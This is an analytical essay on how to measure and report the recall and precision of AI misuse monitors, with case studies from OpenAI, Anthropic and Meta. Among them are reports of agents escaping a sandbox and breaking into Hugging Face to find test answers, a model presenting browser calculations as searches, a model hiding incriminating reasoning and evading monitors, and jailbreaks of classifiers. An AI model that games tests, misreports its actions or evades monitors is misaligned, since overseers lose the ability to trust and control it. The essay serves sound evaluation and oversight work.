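Police forces have the same problem. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, but the estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through a published algorithm from the company PredPol. It mostly selected places that the records already over-represented,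 and would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

To study the feedback, they simulated a year in which officers recorded 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. With those records as input, the algorithm estimated with increasing confidence that most crime happened in the places it had already selected. HRDAG, the human rights research group behind the study, adds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this would happen even if the first records were representative.

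Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why with a simple model. An urn contains red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Suppose visits turn up crime 10% of the time in the first district and 11% in the second. The second district should get 52.4% of the visits, but in the long run it gets almost all of them.

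If the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start. Suppose a company had caught nine cases of misuse in biology and one in cybersecurity, then started assigning its reviewers this way. On average, it would keep 90% of its reviews in biology, even if reviewers were equally likely to find misuse in both.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. If these reports carry half the weight, the paper's formula sends 53.6% of visits to the second district, close to the correct share. For crimes that officers discover themselves, Ensign and colleagues propose discounting the records by how often officers were there. If police spend 90% of their time in one district, the system discards 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. This works only if officers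 find crime at its true rate wherever they go and visit every district at least sometimes. For the same reason, a company can't correct its records for a region that nobody reviews.

### Random audits of unflagged traffic

The most direct way to estimate missed incidents is to have people read a random sample of the conversations the monitor did not flag. If a share *r* of those conversations is misuse, the probability of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This probability is 5% when *r* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so if reviewers find no misuse in *n* conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on *r* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

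If auditors check 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no incidents, the upper limit on the rate of missed incidents is 0.1%. Rule R leaves 9.8 million conversations unflagged, so up to 9,800 of them could be incidents.

| Clean audits | Upper limit on share of misuse | Upper limit on misses | Lowest recall Rule R could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9,800 | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 980 | 4.4% |
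| 588,000 | 0.0005% | 50 | 47% |

At ten minutes each, 588,000 audits would take one person about 62 years. Even if they found no misuse, they would show only that Rule R catches at least 47% of it. There is also about a one in four chance that they would find at least one of the five cases Rule R misses.

Random audits are still worth doing for more common violations, and they are the only remedy here that works without a theory of where the misses are. They can also rule out a very bad failure, such as a monitor that lets through misuse in one conversation in every hundred. But all these limits hold only if auditors recognise misuse when they read it.

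### Sampling where misses are likely

An audit finds more incidents if it samples suspicious conversations more heavily, and it can then correct its estimate for the uneven sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Existing safety models give each item a risk score. The system samples items roughly in proportion to their views multiplied by their scores, and a language model labels the sample. Each label is then weighted in inverse proportion to the item's chance of selection, which removes the bias towards risky items. A small minimum weight in the sampling ensures that every item can be selected.

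In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times for the same number of labels. Weighting too heavily can make the estimate less precise, though. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score made the margin of error 46% narrower, but weighting by the score's fourth power made it 2.9 times wider than weighting by the score did.

For Monitor M, suppose a separate risk score puts 10 of the 14 misses among the 20,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations. The service audits half of those and 10,000 of the remaining 9,976,000. It should find about five misses in the first group and count each as two, which gives the correct estimate of ten. It will almost certainly find none of the other four, but about one audit in 250 will find one, which then counts as nearly 1,000. The method is right on average, but a typical audit will report about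 ten misses and leave out those with low risk scores. If the risk score fails on the same kinds of incidents as the monitor, most misses will have low scores.

### Planted cases and outside reports

A company can also plant test cases in the traffic and count how many the monitor flags. This takes much less work than searching for real misuse. If the monitor flags all 59 planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind is at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

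For very rare events, planted cases may be the only evidence of whether a monitor would catch them. OpenAI's behavioural monitor grades misaligned actions by severity, with the top level reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, the monitor has only ever assigned that level in false alarms or synthetic tests. Those tests can show that the monitor detects the plans its testers imagined, but a real plan might look different.

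Measured recall also depends on where the testers plant the cases. Rule R would flag every planted case in biology and none elsewhere, so its measured recall would equal the share of cases planted in biology. Testers should spread the cases across regions in proportion to the harm expected in each. Even then, planted cases can't show how much real misuse there is.

Outside reports, such as those from victims, security researchers or other companies, reveal real incidents that the company did not find through its own flags. The company can check whether the monitor had flagged each one. If it had flagged seven out of ten, its estimated recall on such incidents is 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

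Reported incidents may also differ from unreported ones. Dobi and colleagues note that some Pinterest users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it, and found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and measured prevalence. Under-reporting is probably worse for chatbot misuse, because the only person in the conversation may be the one misusing the chatbot. A fraud victim might complain, but nobody outside the conversation is likely to notice someone learning to grow a pathogen.

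### Capture-recapture with two monitors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. A company can do the same with two monitors. If the second monitor finds half of the first monitor's confirmed catches, it presumably finds about half of all misuse. The estimate is:

total misuse = (first monitor's catches × second monitor's catches) ÷ cases both caught

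Suppose the service adds a second monitor that looks at account behaviour in all regions and catches 25 of the 50 cases. If its catches are independent of Monitor M's 36, both monitors should catch about 18 of the same cases, and the estimated total is 36 × 25 ÷ 18 = 50, which is correct.

Two monitors rarely catch cases independently, because some misuse is easier to spot than the rest. If they had 24 catches in common, the estimate would fall to 37.5 cases, and Monitor M's recall would appear to be 96% instead of 72%. Monitors that tend to catch different cases cause the opposite error. With only 12 catches in common, the estimate would be 75 cases and the apparent recall would be 48%.

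This method can go badly wrong, as it does with Rule R and Monitor M. Rule R catches 45 cases, including all 36 that Monitor M catches, so the estimated total is 45 × 36 ÷ 36 = 45 cases. That would give Rule R perfect recall, but the estimate leaves out the five cases outside biology because neither monitor could have caught them.

Two classifiers with similar training data are likely to flag too many of the same incidents, so the estimate will usually be too low, though still useful as a minimum. A company is more likely to get close to the true total if it pairs a text classifier with a very different source, such as payment records or outside reports.

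### Simulating a deployment

A company can also forecast how often a model will misbehave and compare the forecast with the number of cases the monitor caught. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's forecasting method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes that model's last response and has the new model write another. An automated grader then checks the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to measure how accurate the forecast was.

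OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models and reports a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors are roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

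Even the median error matters when estimating recall. If a simulation predicts 30 incidents and the monitor catches 18, recall appears to be 60%. If the prediction is off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true number could be 20 or 45, which would make recall 90% or 40%.

Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Where rates changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but overall the evidence of forecasting skill is weaker than the median error suggests.

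The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which is the base rate of misuse in the running example. An event that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. The forecasts also depend on the grader. If it never detects some kind of deception, the predicted and measured rates will both be zero, so the forecast will look perfectly accurate even though the deception was missed.

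*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a way to measure rare failures with fewer labels. The method samples outputs from related versions of the target model that fail more often, then reweights them to estimate the target model's failure rate. With 1,024 labelled outputs, the estimates mostly matched direct counts down to a few failures in 100,000. When the sampled outputs covered the target model's behaviour poorly, some estimates were far too low, and others were far too high because they depended on a single failure. The method suits a model's own failures better than misuse, because a company can't sample from a version of its user base that is more malicious.

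### Automated labels when misuse is rare

Most of these methods need more labels than people can provide, so companies use language models as graders. A grader with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* will report:

measured rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

When misuse is rare, false positives dominate this rate, just as they dominate a monitor's flags. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% can nearly double the measured rate. OpenAI likewise warns in its GPT-5.6 system card that the labels in its simulations may lack precision for rare behaviours.

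Overcounting also occurs in other fields. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) had language models label 2,977 British police incident logs. The models found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of the logs, but correcting for errors found by human reviewers lowered this to 5.0%. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a language model looked for money laundering in transaction data. Among the sampled transactions that a conventional classifier had let through, it flagged 2,474, of which 410 were illicit, so about five in six of these flags were wrong.

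If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate, a method known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a grader with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% reads all ten million conversations. It flags 45 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones, and the correction gives the true total of 50. But if the company's estimate of the false positive rate is off by a twentieth of its true value, the corrected total will be wrong by more than 50 cases. Measuring the rate that precisely would take about four million harmless conversations with reliable human labels.

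Having people check the 1,045 detections would be far easier. At the 83% accuracy that Moosmann and colleagues measured among security staff, a single reviewer would confirm about 37 of the 45 real cases, but would also wrongly confirm about 170 harmless conversations. Pinterest validates its language model against the majority vote of three people. If three reviewers made independent mistakes, their majority vote would still wrongly confirm about 77 harmless conversations, more than the number of real cases the grader had found.

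## Crediting a monitor after an incident

After a serious incident, a company may announce that its monitor had flagged the person or agent responsible, which can mean several things. The flag may have come months before the harm or an hour after it. It may have been triggered by the dangerous part of a conversation or by a swear word. The monitor may have flagged ten accounts that week or half a million. Perhaps nobody read the flag, or someone read it and took a step that made no difference.

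The company can usually tell from its logs when and why the monitor raised the flag. A flag raised after the incident may help investigators but can't have prevented it, and a flag raised for the wrong reason was correct only by luck. To judge whether the flag distinguished this case from harmless ones, the company also needs to know how the monitor treats harmless cases.

### The likelihood ratio of a flag

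The likelihood ratio measures how far a flag sets a case apart:

likelihood ratio = share of harmful cases flagged ÷ share of comparable harmless cases flagged

A flag multiplies the odds of harm by this ratio, as in the odds form of Bayes' rule. Within biology, the ratio is 1 for Rule R and about 40 for Monitor M, which flags 80% of the misuse there (36 of 45 cases) and 2% of the harmless conversations.

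How much credit a monitor deserves depends on which harmless cases count as comparable. Suppose 5,000 of the service's biology conversations are about virology and 30 of those are misuse. Monitor M flags 27 of the 30, but also half of the 4,970 harmless ones, so its ratio among virology conversations is only 90% ÷ 50% = 1.8. If the incident involved a virus, Monitor M deserves much less credit than its record across biology suggests. The comparison cases should therefore resemble the incident as closely as possible.

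A company rarely knows how many cases its monitor missed, which makes the top half of the ratio hard to estimate. But the monitor can't flag more than 100% of harmful cases, so the ratio has a ceiling:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ share of comparable harmless cases flagged

A monitor that flags half of the comparable harmless cases can't have a ratio above 2, even if it never misses an incident. After an incident, a company could estimate this limit within days by checking how many of a few hundred comparable harmless cases the monitor had flagged.

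Sometimes a company adds that its monitor had flagged the same account repeatedly. Two flags with a likelihood ratio of 40 each multiply the odds by 1,600 only if the monitor's errors are independent. A monitor that wrongly flags a virologist's first question will probably wrongly flag the next, so a second flag may add very little evidence. Even a hundred flags from Rule R show only that someone often asks about biology.

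### Tumbler Ridge: flagged and banned, but not reported

According to police, an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring tools had flagged chats describing gun violence, and that staff discussed whether to contact Canadian police.

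O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the sequence of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI banned the account. The reviewers also considered whether to refer the case to the police, but they did not find credible and imminent planning. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, a spokeswoman described the standard for a referral as a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

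The detection looks good. The flag came eight months before the attack, apparently for the right reason, and human reviewers agreed that the account broke the rules. Staff debated calling the police, so the account may also have stood out among those they reviewed. But the ban did not prevent the attack, and it may not have ended the attacker's use of ChatGPT. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. O'Leary gives no dates for that account.

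By the time of the letter, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers could now refer someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account banned in June 2025 under these criteria. The standard in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) is still an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but a user has to reveal less before reviewers can conclude that the risk exists.

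A standard that covers one known case is easy to write, since a rule to refer every banned account would also have covered it. To judge the new standard, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts it covers. Neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post gives the number of accounts that OpenAI flags or bans for violence. In October, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison, and *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that it gave no breakdown. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

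To see why the missing number matters, suppose a company bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the account owners later attack someone.

| Referral standard | Future attackers referred | Other people referred | Likelihood ratio | Referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 of 5 | 100 of 4,995 | 20 | 1 in 51 |
| Flexible | 4 of 5 | 800 of 4,995 | 5 | 1 in 201 |
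| Refer everyone | 5 of 5 | 4,995 of 4,995 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The flexible standard finds two more attackers and reports 700 more harmless people to the police. That may well be worth it when lives are at stake, but each referral is weaker evidence than before, and the police would have to decide how to treat it. Knowing only that a standard would have covered one particular attacker is not enough to tell the last two rows apart.

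The same gap makes it harder to judge OpenAI's original decision not to warn the police. That decision is harder to defend if reviewers saw a handful of accounts like this each year than if they saw thousands. British Columbia sued the company in California in September for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI had too few reviewers to get through all the disturbing chats among millions of messages. A heavy workload could explain a flag that nobody read, but people did read this one. Monitoring records can't establish whether a referral in June 2025 would have stopped the attack the following February, because that depends on what the police could have found and done.

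### The Hugging Face break-in, in hindsight

OpenAI's claim in September 2026 that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in concerns safeguards that were not running at the time. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They began looking for the answers elsewhere, got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to find them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes evidence about four safeguards:

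| Safeguard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity tasks | Evaluations on the models' ExploitGym answers | Would have flagged the high-risk answers |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission | Recorded runs from the incident | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Production instructions and agent software | New ExploitGym runs | Attempts to compromise off-limits infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold |
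| The current monitor of agents' written reasoning | No test described | Would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in |

OpenAI calls the results for auto-review and for the production instructions preliminary. The instructions are not a monitor, so any credit for the 100-fold drop should go to them rather than to monitoring.

The result does not show that the classifiers can recognise an agent going beyond its task. ExploitGym asks models to do offensive security work, and OpenAI switches these classifiers off for the test to measure what the models can do. A rule that flagged all offensive security would have flagged the same answers, along with those of agents that kept to their assignment. Such a rule might have prevented the break-in, because the agents could not have done the test with it running. The result is still relevant to customers, since OpenAI doesn't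 want to offer exploit development to everyone.

Auto-review judges individual actions, so its result comes closer to showing that it can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. But OpenAI does not give the number of runs it tested or the share of harmless actions that auto-review would have flagged. If auto-review flagged one in five harmless actions in the same evaluation, the likelihood ratio of a flag could be at most 5. Flagging most of the dangerous actions might stop an agent if the first block ends the run, but it might not if the agent can keep trying other routes, and these agents rarely gave up.

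OpenAI had suitable material for measuring false alarms. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks (22%) made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so runs on the other 700 could have supplied many examples of agents doing assigned security work. A later test allowed a cleaner comparison. OpenAI gave models hard ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with off-limits targets, with the safeguards monitoring but not intervening. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests. The company could have compared how often its safeguards flagged those runs and the other 44%, but it published only the rate of attempts. It also gave no rate when it warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work.

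The claim about the reasoning monitor has another weakness, because OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident. The company says hindsight helped it find a larger share of this kind of behaviour when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs. If the same lessons went into the monitor, the break-in helped shape it and can't also be an independent test of it. Earthquake researchers insist on alarms specified in advance for the same reason.

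Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff and existing tools had noticed signs of trouble well before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and also saw forbidden internet access | No response described |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
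| July 5 | An alert led responders to a shared software service that agents had taken over | OpenAI took the service offline and blocked known routes, then resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, having reached the internet through a flaw unknown at the time | None until after July 19 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

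OpenAI's tools raised alerts about related activity two weeks before the break-in and again six days before it. The company acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It does not explain the on-call advice of June 27. The alert may have looked routine, because a test of hacking skill produces activity that resembles hacking. Within such a test, a general alert about suspicious activity may have a likelihood ratio close to 1. But the responders had already learned that the agents were using a shared service in ways nobody had intended, which was much more specific evidence than a general alert.

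An alert one day before the break-in would not have prevented it if staff had made the same decision. The new rules for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the findings of June 27 should have led to a pause. The rule also makes the false alarm rate more important, because each false alarm that staff can't clear in that time will stop a harmless run.

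### Anthropic's selected successes

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found and warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse".

Five of the cases are about biology. Anthropic describes the people as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. They had got around its regional restrictions, and some had obscured what they were working on, but the same research could have helped to develop vaccines or medicines. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the researchers' names partly because it was uncertain about their aims. These cases are clearly true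 positives if "harmful" means breaking the rules on access, but nobody outside the projects can say whether they are true or false positives if it means real biological misuse.

The biology classifier's part in the five cases also varied a great deal:

| Research | What the classifier did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Blocked a request for help with a grant application | Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform behind them returned within days |
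| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models | The researcher used Anthropic's weakest models for weeks and got limited help |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Did not block it | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of venom molecules, mainly for new medicines | Left it largely unimpeded | Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions |
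| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Left it largely unimpeded | Anthropic banned the accounts for the same reason |

In the first case, the flag came before Claude gave the requested help, and people acted on it. They were suspicious partly because a military institute was to carry out the research, which is a different kind of evidence from the content of the request. We can't tell how much the classifier's own flag contributed without knowing how often it blocks similar applications from ordinary virologists, and Anthropic doesn't give that figure. The ban had a limited effect. The platform's developer built a system that sent biology requests to more permissive models, and the virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit its results.

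The first two cases can't establish Anthropic's conclusion that its classifiers "robustly guard" the content they are designed to restrict. The cases were selected, and if someone else got dangerous help without Anthropic noticing, that case could not have appeared in the report. The other three cases give stronger support to a different conclusion, that a classifier can't reliably judge intent in highly technical dual-use research. A few examples are enough to show that such work can get through, and Anthropic openly says it designed the classifier to allow it.

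One result in the report is closer to a measurement than the case studies are, because the search behind it began with a defined group and period and also counted the unremarkable results. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. If "most" means at least 18, then no more than 17 had that potential, and a rule that flagged every one of these efforts would be wrong at least half the time, even if all dual-use work counted as harmful.

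Larger samples can also be selective. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only those with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. It concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Attackers who reach those stages probably leave more detail behind, so the sample may exaggerate how common such attackers are.

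Case reports can be defended against these criticisms on the grounds that they exist to warn people and help them learn. Anthropic says it hopes its findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns and give governments a clearer view of how threats develop. A developer who reads that a reseller is sending blocked requests to a competitor's model can start looking for the same trick immediately, without knowing how common it is. A random sample of misuse would mostly contain familiar cases, and waiting for reliable error rates would delay the warning. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists several sources for the company's leads, including its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information, so a case study is not necessarily a claim about a classifier.

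That reply is sound as long as people use the reports for that purpose. Anthropic goes beyond that purpose when it calls its classifiers' protection robust based on two cases, and journalists or regulators could easily make the same mistake with a report full of successes.

### Meta's proactive rate

A company can also turn its successes into a percentage. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes a "proactive rate" for several kinds of rule-breaking content:

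proactive rate = items the company found before any user reported them ÷ all items it acted on

The formula credits Meta for content it detects before users complain, but leaves out content that neither Meta nor its users found. Suppose the hypothetical service uses Monitor M, which catches 36 cases of misuse and misses 14. If outsiders report two of the 14, the service's proactive rate for confirmed misuse is 36 ÷ 38, or 95%, although its recall over all traffic is 72%. If better reporting tools then raise the number reported from two to ten, the rate falls to 36 ÷ 46, or 78%, even though the monitor is no worse and the service is dealing with more of the misuse.

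False alarms can raise the rate, because the formula counts every item the company acted on, including its mistakes. If the service blocked everything Rule R flags and acted on one report from outside, its proactive rate would be 200,000 ÷ 200,001, or 99.9995%.

Raw totals have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to a US centre that handles child exploitation cases in the first half of 2026. Such a total can rise because there is more abuse, detection has improved or the company reports weaker cases.

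The proactive rate is useful on a social network, where victims and bystanders can see harmful posts. A low rate there means Meta often acts only after someone has seen the harm and complained. But outsiders seldom see anything to report with a chatbot, so a monitor could miss nearly all misuse and still have a proactive rate close to 100%.

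## Reporting a monitor's performance

AI developers publish most of their figures on monitors in system cards, the documents they release with new models. The monitor section of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives the recall figures already mentioned, 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. It doesn't report precision, false positive rates, confidence intervals or the number of test cases. It also doesn't report how a simple rule performed on the same cases.

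### Recall on a hard test set

Even as measures of recall, the two figures are hard to interpret without the number of test cases. If the biology test had 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. With 1,000 cases, it would run from 93% to 96%.

The result also depends on how OpenAI chose the cases. Some were borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, some came from the company's investigators, and others were synthetic. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked them. A deliberately difficult set may understate recall on ordinary misuse, and a set built partly from known cases may overstate recall on kinds of misuse nobody has found yet. A reader also cannot conclude that the monitor handles biology better than cybersecurity, because the cybersecurity cases may have been harder. Figures like these are most useful for comparing two monitors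 on the same cases. OpenAI made this comparison and found that its reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

The card also splits recall by what the monitor reads. In cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on users' prompts, 79.8% on the model's responses and 80.6% overall. If "overall" means that either check flagged the case, the two checks seem to miss mostly the same cases, because two checks with independent errors would have caught about 95%. Checking prompts as well as responses would then add less than a percentage point of recall.

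OpenAI does report both kinds of error for the model's own refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests and did not refuse 98.9% of benign ones. OpenAI could report the same two rates for the monitor.

### Ten times as much blocked

OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. The increase could come from the new activation classifiers or from a broader definition of what to block. It probably doesn't come from a much better reasoning monitor, since the new monitor performed about as well as its predecessor. OpenAI presents the increase as part of a more conservative approach that can cause friction for benign users, which suggests that at least some of it comes from the broader definition.

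Almost anything in a risky field can be called "potentially harmful." Suppose the hypothetical service kept Monitor M's 4,000 flags and also flagged 36,000 other biology conversations at random. It could truthfully announce that it was blocking ten times as much potentially harmful activity, but it would expect to catch fewer than two more cases of misuse.

A fall in flags is just as ambiguous. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. If the monitor's recall had halved, the flags would have halved too, even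 if behaviour had not changed. Planting the same misbehaviour in both models' transcripts would help distinguish these explanations.

Astra's card includes a better comparison, from SecureBio's tests of the models with their safeguards:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Risky biology requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign biology requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |
| Difference (points) | 65 | 78 |
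| Likelihood ratio of a refusal | about 66 | about 18 |

Astra discriminates better than Sol when measured by the difference between the refusal rates for risky and benign requests. But each refusal is weaker evidence that a request was risky, because refusals of benign requests rose nearly fivefold while refusals of risky ones rose by only a quarter. If risky requests were rare, the share of refusals that were right would fall to a little over a quarter of its previous level. Sol's 99% rate of allowing benign requests is rounded, but even if the true rate were 98.5%, the likelihood ratio (the refusal rate for risky requests divided by the rate for benign ones) would have more than halved. Whether Astra's safeguards are an improvement depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

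### Flag rates on real traffic

Anthropic's papers on its classifiers give figures for both attacks and ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. These classifiers cut the success rate of about 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later two-stage system with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

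At the hypothetical service, 0.38% would be 38,000 conversations and 0.05% would be 5,000. A flag rate also puts a ceiling on precision, because a monitor can't catch more misuse than there is:

precision ≤ base rate ÷ flag rate

With 50 cases of misuse in ten million conversations, precision could be at most 0.13% at the higher flag rate. At the lower rate of one in 2,000, it could be at most 1%, so at least 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

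A low flag rate can also rule out region-wide flagging. Biology makes up 2% of the service's traffic, so a monitor that flagged 0.05% of all conversations flagged at most 2.5% of biology conversations. It might still have flagged every conversation in a smaller field, such as virology.

Anthropic later reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure is hard to compare with these rates because it counts sessions and covers a much wider set of blocked topics. When a company changes both the policy and the unit of measurement, comparing flag rates doesn't show whether the classifier has improved.

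### What outside reviewers could check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including tests of the monitoring and some important limitations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the report on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

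Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. People who rely on public documents may therefore overestimate how well a monitor works. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions but could not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

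The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.6 directly by looking for ways around them. OpenAI let the testers see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and each classifier decision as it happened. In every round, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks (methods that work for many forbidden requests), often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, but the institute expects further testing to find more like them. A recall of 80.6% on a fixed set of cases can't predict how well the monitor will do against people who keep changing their approach.

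Preparing for an outside review can expose a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed.

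Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic gives the counts at each stage, so readers can see that Claude did not review the other 472 million or so transcripts. Finding all four known incidents is only a weak test of recall, since a search with a true recall of 47% would find all four about one time in 20. The four were also alike, as all came from tests by the same outside partner in an environment that someone had connected to the internet by mistake.

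### What a monitor report should contain

Medical researchers have checklists for this kind of reporting. STARD covers studies of diagnostic tests, and TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, including those built with machine learning. Much of what they require also applies to misuse monitors.

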